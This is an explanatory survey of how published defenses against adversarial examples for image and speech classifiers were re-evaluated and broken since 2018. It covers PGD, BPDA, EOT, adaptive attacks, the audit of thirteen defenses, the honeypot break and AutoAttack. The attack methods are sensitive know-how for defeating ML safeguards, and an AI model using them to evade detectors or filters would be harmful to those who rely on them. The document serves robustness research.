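# Re-evaluations of published defenses against adversarial examples since 2018

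## What a robustness claim says and how attacks test it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small permitted limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In a typical example, an attacker adds a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it an ostrich, while a person still sees the same dog. Researchers reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) put the number of papers on the subject at over 3,000 since their previous survey, which had covered the field up to the start of 2018.

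Many of these papers propose a defense, such as a new way of training the model, a filter in front of it, or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The authors attack their own defense and publish the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly, which is its robust accuracy. Other researchers have often retested such defenses with stronger attacks and found much lower figures. An audit is an independent re-evaluation of this kind, under the conditions that the defense's authors chose.

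### The threat model

A claim of "60% robust accuracy" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and point out that a robustness claim without one is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

The goal is usually any wrong answer at all. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker needs one particular wrong answer.

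The attacker's capabilities are defined by how much the input may change. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. Every pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The common limit lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031, because programs tend to rescale brightness to between 0 and 1. The largest change to any single value is called the ℓ∞ distance, and the limit on it is written ε. Some papers instead limit the ℓ2 distance, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

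Carlini and colleagues concede that a limit on the size of an attacker's changes matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also expect anyone testing a defense to stay within the limit it claims. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an ℓ2 change of 2 may be interesting, but it does not refute the paper.

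The last part is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defense. A black-box attacker knows none of these, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs, or may build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer to the target. Transfer still works surprisingly well. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public image models and used them to mislead six commercial systems, with success rates of 22% to 100% in their tests of identity manipulation and filter evasion.

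Most defense papers claim white-box robustness, which is strictly stronger than black-box robustness. White-box evaluation gives the attacker knowledge of the defense because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule of assuming that the enemy knows the mechanism. A defender may still keep a small, replaceable secret. This can be a set of random numbers that the defense draws anew for each input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

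### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Ordinary accuracy is an average that a few thousand test images estimate well, whereas robust accuracy concerns the worst case. An image counts as robust only if no permitted change fools the model, and with seventeen possible values for each of 3,072 numbers, there are far too many candidates to try. Random trials hardly help. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

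So researchers search for a bad input with an attack, and the evidence from that search is lopsided. If the attack succeeds, the model is vulnerable on that image. If it fails, the image may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. The measured figure can therefore only be too high. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this as a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss under the worst permitted changes and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ its average loss under the changes that a particular attack $f$ finds. Then

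$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

A good score against $f$ can come from a low $L$ or from high obscurity, and the score alone doesn't show which. One test case was PixelDefend, a filter that moves an image towards more typical pixel patterns before classification. It scored 75% under a replication of the original evaluation and below 10% under the re-evaluation's own attack, so at least 65 percentage points of its apparent robustness were obscurity.

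In a hypothetical example, a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images before any attack. A weak attack makes it misclassify 30 of those 90. A stronger attack makes it misclassify 45 of the 90, but these include only 22 of the 30 that the weak attack broke. The model still classifies the other 8 correctly under the stronger attack.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
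| Weak attack alone | 30 | 60% |
| Strong attack alone | 45 | 45% |
| Either attack | 53 | 37% |

A paper that ran only the weak attack would report 60%, and one that ran both and took the worse result would report 45%. But a real attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, so the more accurate figure is 37%. Even that is an upper bound, since a third attack might break more.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named this per-image counting "attack bundling" and showed that reporting only the strongest single attack can greatly overstate robustness. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under any single attack but 0% when the attacks are bundled. Bundling assumes that the attacker can test several candidates before committing to one. A white-box attacker can do this on their own copy of the model, but under some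 black-box conditions the attacker cannot.

Only a mathematical proof that no permitted change can succeed gives a bound from the other side, and most defenses come without one.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. (The network first computes a raw score for each class, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.) The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. PGD repeats one update:

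$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns every value to the permitted range around the original image.

With a limit of 8, an attack can change a brightness value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. It starts at a random point in that range, such as 125, and moves in steps of 2. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 127. A second positive gradient would take it to 129, but the projection cuts this back to 128. On a later step, after the other pixels have changed, the gradient for this value may be negative, and the value falls to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values this way at once. If the model's answer is still correct after the last step, the attacker can restart from another random point.

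*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much measured robustness depends on the effort put into the attack. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, to 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and to 45.8% against twenty. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the seven-step perturbations were computed on an independently trained copy and transferred, so an evaluation that used only this black-box attack would have reported accuracy 14 points higher than the equivalent white-box one.

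Their network owed its resistance to adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated along the way. Formally, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. This method lowers accuracy on clean images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with normal training. Its success also depends on the attack used during training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step method at large perturbation limits, the network adapted to the narrow set of examples that method produces and had no resistance to PGD.

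They also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence about the networks they studied, but only if following the gradients leads an attack toward higher loss.

### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

Some defenses make a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist, which is called gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described this category in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) and showed that an attacker can get around it by training a substitute model with smooth gradients, attacking the substitute, and transferring the resulting examples to the target. Against one defense that masked gradients, this method fooled the target at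 rates up to 71.25%.

For example, thermometer encoding, a defense presented in 2018, replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness nearly always leaves the row unchanged, and occasionally flips a digit. The encoding is therefore a step function. Its slope is zero on the steps and undefined at the jumps between them, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

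Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, for such components. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defense, staircase included. When he computes gradients on the way back, he swaps the staircase for a smooth ramp of about the same shape. If the component is a filter $g$ that returns nearly the image it received, the stand-in can be the identity function:

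$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Using the stand-in only on the backward pass makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using it on both the forward and backward passes works far worse, or fails, because the attacker is then optimizing against a different model from the one deployed.

The defense authors' own attack left thermometer encoding with 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. The encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives 47%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker.

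Random defenses cause a different difficulty. If the model resizes the image at random or switches off random neurons, a gradient from one draw describes a model that will not exist on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ draws $r_i$ of the randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

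Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) invented expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to attack classifiers with physical objects, which are seen from random camera angles and in random lighting. Their 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same averaging works on defenses that use randomness. One such defense resized and padded each image at random, and its authors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though the auditors counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

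### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

BPDA and EOT only help an attacker who knows what the defense is. In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores the defense and crafts examples that fool the undefended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the particular defense. The two can give very different results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested a classifier with an extra output class reserved for adversarial inputs. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of the examples from an oblivious attack. When they attacked the defended classifier itself, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model.

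Running a well-known attack at its default settings does not count as adaptive, since people tuned those settings on earlier defenses. A single failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defense is robust. Another detector in the same study ran the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and rejected inputs on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that their loss was poorly suited to gradient descent, replaced it with one averaged over several fixed copies of the network, and fooled the detector 98% of the time.

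In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they examined.

### The audits of 2017 and 2018

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one. Six were markedly weaker than their authors had believed, even against an oblivious attack. Under adaptive attack, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detector with random neurons was the only one they would not call completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times larger, though still invisible to the eye.

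In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses in nine papers from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defense was used alone. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which redraws an image with a generative network before classifying it and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two papers whose claims the attacks could not reduce both used forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

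## Auditing by hand: the 2020 study of thirteen defenses

By 2020 most new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, so Tramèr and colleagues asked whether readers could now trust the resulting figures. They broke thirteen defenses and published a record of how they attacked each one, including the attempts that failed.

### Choosing the defenses

All thirteen papers had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, so independent reviewers had judged each one interesting and sound. The auditors also required each defense to illustrate some concept clearly. When two defenses relied on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the auditors chose only one.

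An audit that reported only successful attacks could make any group of defenses look weak. Tramèr and colleagues state that they did not choose defenses by result. Their study covers every defense they initially selected, including some that turned out to fail in similar ways.

That removes one bias, but the sample still isn't random. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses for variety, so breaking all thirteen doesn't establish a failure rate for published defenses in general. They also left out defenses that consist only of adversarial training, the approach that had held up best in 2018, and one peer reviewer pointed out this gap. Their paper received mixed first reviews at NeurIPS, partly because of how they had chosen the defenses, and the conference accepted it after several rounds of discussion.

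### From the paper to an attack

The auditors first read each paper for reasons the defense might be vulnerable despite its evaluation. They then read the source code, which every group had either published or provided on request, and which could clear up ambiguities in the paper. For instance, the paper on Mixup inference described one adaptive attack in its main text and a different one in its appendix, and the code showed that its authors had run the weaker of the two.

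From this reading, the auditors formed a few hypotheses about where the evaluation had gone wrong, which they tested by building an attack. They wrote a loss that gradient descent could plausibly optimize, chose an optimization method, and revised the attack based on the results. They started with the simplest loss they could and added to it only when it failed.

EMPIR classifies inputs by a majority vote of three networks. The auditors attacked it by averaging the three networks' class probabilities and running PGD on the average. They knew this was an imperfect target, since a class can win the vote with two networks even if the third gives it no probability, but they tried it anyway. The attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't build a better one.

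The auditors wanted to find out whether the original evaluation had been adequate, and a large drop in accuracy shows that it was not, even if accuracy stays well above 0%. They therefore had to judge when to stop. One defense, asymmetrical adversarial training, kept 11% accuracy in one version and 37% in another. The auditors argued that these figures were close to the defense's true robustness because nothing in the design suggested gradient masking and their attack was simple enough to leave little room for bugs. Running the attack for 200 steps instead of 100, with ten restarts, lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

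Before publishing, the researchers wrote to the groups behind all thirteen defenses and offered code or adversarial examples so that each group could check the result. Twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not respond.

### The thirteen results

Most figures in the table below are robust accuracy. The figure for one detector is its detection rate, the share of adversarial inputs it catches. For two defenses, the auditors measured distortion, the size of the change an attacker needs, which should be much larger for a robust model than for an undefended one. Unless a row gives another setting, the data are CIFAR-10 images and the ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or 0.031. A dash means Tramèr and colleagues quote no original headline figure.

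| Defense and idea | Measure | Reported | After the audit | Main error in the original evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All: keep only the largest activations in each layer, which scrambles the gradients | Accuracy, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | No black-box attack directly on the model |
| Error-correcting codes: many two-way classifiers jointly spell out a code word for each class | Accuracy | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
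| Ensemble diversity: train several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | Accuracy, limit 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Attack stopped after ten small steps |
| EMPIR: majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | Accuracy | 13.5% at limit 0.1 | 1.5% at limit 0.031 | No attack fitted to the ensemble |
| Rethinking cross-entropy: train features to land near a fixed point for each class | Accuracy | 24% at the start of the audit | Under 0.5% | Attack loss unsuited to the model |
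| Mixup inference: average the predictions over blends of the input with other images | Accuracy, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients |
| ME-Net: delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | Accuracy | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | No averaging over the random deletions |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training: one adversarially trained detector per class | Accuracy, at 5% false alarms | 30%; 55% with the detectors alone | 11%; 37% | Loss tried to fool every detector |
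| Generative classifiers: score how well each class explains the image, and reject odd scores | Accuracy | – | At most 1% | Loss mixed four terms when one decided the class |
| Turning a weakness into a strength: reject inputs that noise can flip or that an attack flips too slowly | Accuracy | – | 0%, with no attack detected | Loss of four competing terms |
| The Odds are Odd: reject inputs whose logits shift under added noise | Detection rate | 71.4% | 0% | Attacks left telltale confidence levels |
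| Sparse Fourier transform: compress the image before classifying it | Distortion, in changed pixels (handwritten digits) | Over 75% accuracy at 55 pixels | Median of 14.8 pixels fools it | No adaptive attack |
| Temporal dependency: compare the transcript of a partial recording with the full transcript | Distortion of speech audio | – | Median of 46 fools it | Adaptive attack failed even with unlimited distortion |

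The table's 24% for the cross-entropy defense is the accuracy the auditors started from, which they do not label as the published figure. The ME-Net figures come from the auditors' rerun of the original attack, which agreed with the published results. EMPIR's two figures were measured under different perturbation limits, and the audited figure is lower even though the auditors' attack had the smaller limit.

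The two distortion results need to be compared with those for an undefended model. Fooling an ordinary digit classifier takes a median of 15 changed pixels, so the Fourier defense had no measurable benefit. The speech defense raised the required distortion from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 possible values. Tramèr and colleagues judge that most of the thirteen defenses added no robustness over a baseline model. For example, the adversarially trained network used with mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy without the defense and 43.9% with it.

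The last of the detectors, Turning a weakness into a strength, checked images for two signs left by earlier attacks. It rejected images near a decision boundary, whose labels change when noise is added, and images too far from one, whose labels an attack needs many steps to change. The paper assumed that no adversarial example could pass both tests. The auditors made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back towards the original image by binary search until it passed both. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections, and to below 1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

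### Six themes and a preference for simplicity

Tramèr and colleagues group the attack strategies that worked into six themes. The most common, which they assign to seven of the thirteen defenses, is to attack the whole defense. If the attacker can compute gradients through a filter or other preprocessing step, the attack should include that step. They broke the Fourier defense as soon as they rewrote its compression step in software that computes gradients automatically.

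Six defenses illustrate a second theme, which is to find the components that matter and attack those. This is compatible with the first theme, though it can look like the opposite. A complicated defense often depends on one or two of its parts, and an attack on these can go wrong in fewer ways than an attack on everything at once.

Two themes concern the loss. The first is to choose a more convenient objective, which helped against six defenses. The attacker can aim at each wrong class in turn and keep the best result, or can push an image until the network's internal representation of it matches that of a clean image from another class. Matching representations works well against detectors, since any statistic they compute from the representation will look normal. The second theme is to use a consistent loss, one whose increase always brings the attack closer to success. An inconsistent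 loss is worse than one that is merely hard to optimize, because even a perfect optimizer could maximize it without fooling the defense. The auditors found inconsistent losses in five cases.

The fifth theme is to try different optimization methods, with enough steps and restarts, and to use black-box attacks where gradients are useless. It also applied to five defenses.

The last theme is that a defense combined with adversarial training should use a strong adaptive attack during training. The auditors mark this theme for three defenses, all of which were less robust than plain adversarial training. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

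The auditors put simplicity above all six. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers, because when an attack fails, the attacker has to work out whether the defense works or the attack is flawed. If the attack is plain gradient descent on a single loss term, the failure has few possible explanations, and the attacker can test them one by one. If it uses four weighted terms and an approximated gradient, any of them might be at fault.

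None of the themes applies to more than seven defenses, which supports the auditors' claim that no single strategy would have been enough. They also warn against turning their attacks into templates. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust.

### Why adaptive evaluations still failed

Adaptive testing, which had become more common since 2017 and had looked like the solution to inflated results, was less common in this sample than the auditors estimated it was overall. By the auditors' own summaries, four of the thirteen papers (on the Fourier transform, cross-entropy, error-correcting codes and EMPIR) contain no explicit adaptive evaluation. The other nine are more worrying because their authors ran the adaptive tests that earlier audits had asked for and still reported figures that were too high.

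Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem is methodological rather than technical. Auditors had to invent BPDA to break certain defenses in 2018, but in 2020 they needed only well-known tools. The ensemble-diversity defense was a partial exception, because the final attack used against it had not been available to the defense's authors. By then, more and larger steps and a few restarts had already reduced accuracy from 48% to 7%.

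"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" attributes the flawed evaluations to a tendency to reuse "adaptive" attacks that had beaten earlier defenses without adapting them to the new ones. It suggests that past audits may be partly to blame, because they usually published only the final, successful attack, and not how the auditors had found it or what they had tried before. Readers could therefore copy the attack without learning how to design one for a new defense.

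This explanation is plausible, though the auditors only suspect it and do not test it. Incentives may matter as much as skill, because an author who breaks their own defense usually has no paper to publish. One peer reviewer noted that defense authors "may intentionally or unintentionally neglect strong adaptive attacks", and a better tutorial does not help when the neglect is intentional.

### What an audit costs

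If audits took months of expert work, it would be unreasonable to expect one for every defense. A case from later in 2020 gives an idea of the real cost. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed to catch attackers with honeypots. During training, they plant a weakness in the network, called a trapdoor: a small pattern that makes the network assign any image containing it to a particular class. An attacker's search for adversarial examples then tends to find this artificial shortcut before any natural one. The defense records the average internal activations φ that the trapdoor produces and compares them with the activations h(x) of each incoming image:

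$$\operatorname{sim}(h(x),\phi)=\frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|}$$

If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the defense rejects the image. With trapdoors for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it caught 94% to 100% of the examples from six standard attacks, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Shan and colleagues also tried several adaptive attacks, including some in which the attacker had full knowledge of the trapdoors, and reported that the defense withstood them.

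Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The defense's claimed AUC was at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, even when that attack could use changes 6.3 times larger.

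Carlini's first attack added a penalty for being detected to the usual loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\,\operatorname{sim}(h(x+\delta),\phi)$$

The weight λ sets the importance of evading the detector relative to fooling the classifier. Carlini tuned it by hand, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. A hundred steps of gradient descent reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formulation without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

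With a fixed weight, the attack may use its limited changes to make a wrong answer more wrong while the image is still detectable. The second attack therefore switches between two modes. While the classifier is still right, the attack targets the classifier and removes from each step the part that would affect detection. Once the classifier is wrong, it targets only the detector. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. It flagged none of the adversarial images, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%. An attacker who doesn't know φ can estimate it by generating ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations, because the defense is designed to make these resemble the trapdoor.

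Carlini recorded every keystroke of the work and gives the timeline in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). Setup took the first 26 minutes. After 44 minutes, a plain PGD attack reproduced the published results, which showed that his own code was correct. He first broke the defense after 72 minutes and had the final attack after 142. The timeline gives an AUC of 0.40 for the first break, and its AUC values differ slightly from those in the paper.

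Carlini says two and a half hours is not unusual and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses took similarly long. At that rate, all thirteen would take less than a working week. The estimate is for a specialist who had been breaking defenses for years, and it counts from when he first opened the code, which Shan and colleagues had shared with him. A newcomer would need longer, as would anyone who first had to rebuild the defense from its description. Computing time can be a greater constraint. Tramèr and colleagues left one variant of ME-Net untested because training it adversarially needs about ten years of processor time.

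Carlini concludes that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defense, and that most of the work is mechanical. His own result fits this, since he needed only ordinary gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. The result also means the conference reviewers had accepted a claim that an afternoon's work would have disproved.

### Replies, and what a break leaves standing

Carlini had approached Shan and colleagues after the conference accepted their paper, and they added his attacks to the final version. They write that these attacks "effectively break the base version" of the defense, and they propose two repairs. One is to compare a different random selection of neurons each time, so that the attacker cannot aim at a fixed signature. The other is to plant several trapdoors per class. They call their results on these repairs preliminary. Carlini calls his break partial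 because he did not test the amended defense and leaves open whether a stronger attack would beat it.

The thirteen teams disputed little, at least in the replies that Tramèr and colleagues report. The Mixup team advised the auditors on which version to test. The team behind *Turning a weakness into a strength* said it had deliberately left out the step in PGD that keeps only the sign of the gradient. This omission weakened the team's own attack and also affected the defense, because the detector runs PGD to count how many steps an image needs. The auditors think the defense would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

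A fair objection is that an audit tests one implementation with particular settings, so a bug or a poor choice in it is weak evidence against the underlying idea. Tramèr and colleagues concede this and accept that some versions of the techniques might improve robustness.

Some of their results support this. When they removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked only the underlying network, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinarily trained network has almost no resistance at this perturbation limit, so training on damaged and repaired images did seem to make the network somewhat more robust. They also expect their attack on The Odds are Odd to be less effective if the same detector is used with an adversarially trained network.

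But even if a better version of the defense might work, the published figure can still be wrong. A paper that reports 57% accuracy under attack makes a claim about a specific model, and that claim is false if another attack within the same limits reduces accuracy to 5%. Anyone who still believes in the idea has to build the better version and attack it properly. That seems a long way off for a defense such as k-Winners Take All, which made an adversarially trained network almost defenseless.

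Another objection concerns the auditors' belief that adaptive attacks must be designed by hand. A peer reviewer observed that little more than a better-tuned PGD was enough to break many of the thirteen defenses, and asked Tramèr and colleagues how many had really needed a careful adaptive attack. The ensemble-diversity defense clearly had not, since most of the attack's success came from taking more and larger steps. The detectors did need one, because someone first had to work out a loss for fooling the classifier and the detector together. The auditors also wrote that no automated tool would ever evaluate defenses comprehensively. Carlini later tested AI agents on this kind of work in *AutoAdvExBench*, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defenses it attacked.

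## Auditing with a fixed set of attacks: AutoAttack

By 2020, a specialist could break a weak defense in an afternoon, but new defenses far outnumbered the specialists willing to check them. Croce and Hein, at the University of Tübingen, had found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works without new tuning for every defense. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack and fixed all of the settings in advance, so that anyone could run it without making any choices.

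Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, come from separate work by Croce, Hein and colleagues and search for adversarial examples differently.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD requires choosing a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein also point out that PGD takes the same steps whether it runs for 50 iterations or 1,000, and that it never checks whether those steps are increasing the loss. In their tests the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 iterations may be little stronger than a much shorter one.

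Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs and leaves the user only the number of iterations to set. It begins with large steps that explore the whole permitted range and shortens them when progress slows. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous move, which is called momentum:

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\eta_t\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

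$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+0.75\,(z_{t+1}-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the current step size and $\Pi$ is again the projection onto the permitted range. Suppose a brightness value has just moved from 120 to 122, the step size is 4, and the gradient is positive. Ordinary PGD would move the value to 126. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that step, which is 3, and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is 0.5, so the value becomes 125.5. Early steps are large enough that each could undo the last, and momentum preserves some of the earlier direction.

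The starting step size is $2\varepsilon$, twice the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8, the step is 16, the full width of the range from 112 to 128, so an ordinary step moves a value to one end of its range wherever it was before.

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, which it places at fixed fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations:

$$p_0=0,\qquad p_1=0.22,\qquad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\ 0.06)$$

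With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval gives the attack time to explore, and the shorter later ones let it reduce its step size more often as it nears a good point.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Since the last checkpoint, the loss has risen on fewer than 75% of the steps. In the first interval of 22 steps, this means 16 rises or fewer.
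2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles. The loss could repeatedly rise slightly over three steps and drop all the way back on the fourth, which would satisfy the 75% requirement with no net increase.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Shorter steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best image found.

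Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. All the attacks had 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy as the loss, and on 35 and 37 models with two other losses. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the PGD version that was most often the best, depending on the loss. The best fixed step size varied from model to model, but Auto-PGD got these results without anyone having to tune the step size.

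Most of its losses came on models where PGD did best with the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ throughout. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking in these models. If the gradients are misleading, huge steps turn PGD into a sort of informed random search, which may work better than following the gradients carefully.

### Cross-entropy and the DLR loss

For some models the choice of loss matters far more than the step size. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of cross-entropy is then

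$$\nabla_x \text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If an image has logits (10, 7, 2) and the first class is correct, the class probabilities are about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003, so the weights on the three logit gradients are about −0.048, 0.047 and 0.0003. These weights are small, but PGD uses only the sign of the weighted sum of the gradients, so it can still follow the gradient.

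Multiplying every logit by 100 gives (1000, 700, 200). The model still gives the same answer on every image, because the order of the logits is unchanged. But the second class now has a probability of $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$, and the number format neural networks usually use can't represent a positive number much below $10^{-45}$. The computer rounds the wrong classes' probabilities to 0 and the correct one's to 1. All three weights become exactly zero, so the gradient is zero too and the attack stays where it started. A developer can therefore mask a model's gradients, perhaps unintentionally, by training it to produce large logits.

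A CIFAR-10 defense that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a cross-entropy gradient of zero for almost every brightness value. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, even plain PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the defense's robustness.

They wanted a loss that nobody could defeat by rescaling. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides one gap between logits by another:

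$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i\;-\;z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits (10, 7, 2), the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.375. For (1000, 700, 200), it is −300/800, which is also −0.375. The factor of 100 cancels, so the gradient with respect to the image is the same for both models.

When the model classifies an image correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It reaches 0 when a wrong class ties with the correct one and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit, so increasing it always moves the image towards misclassification. The denominator includes the third-largest logit because using the gap between the top two would make the loss equal −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack with no gradient to follow.

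An older alternative, the Carlini-Wagner loss, is the numerator of DLR. It avoids the vanishing probabilities but still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

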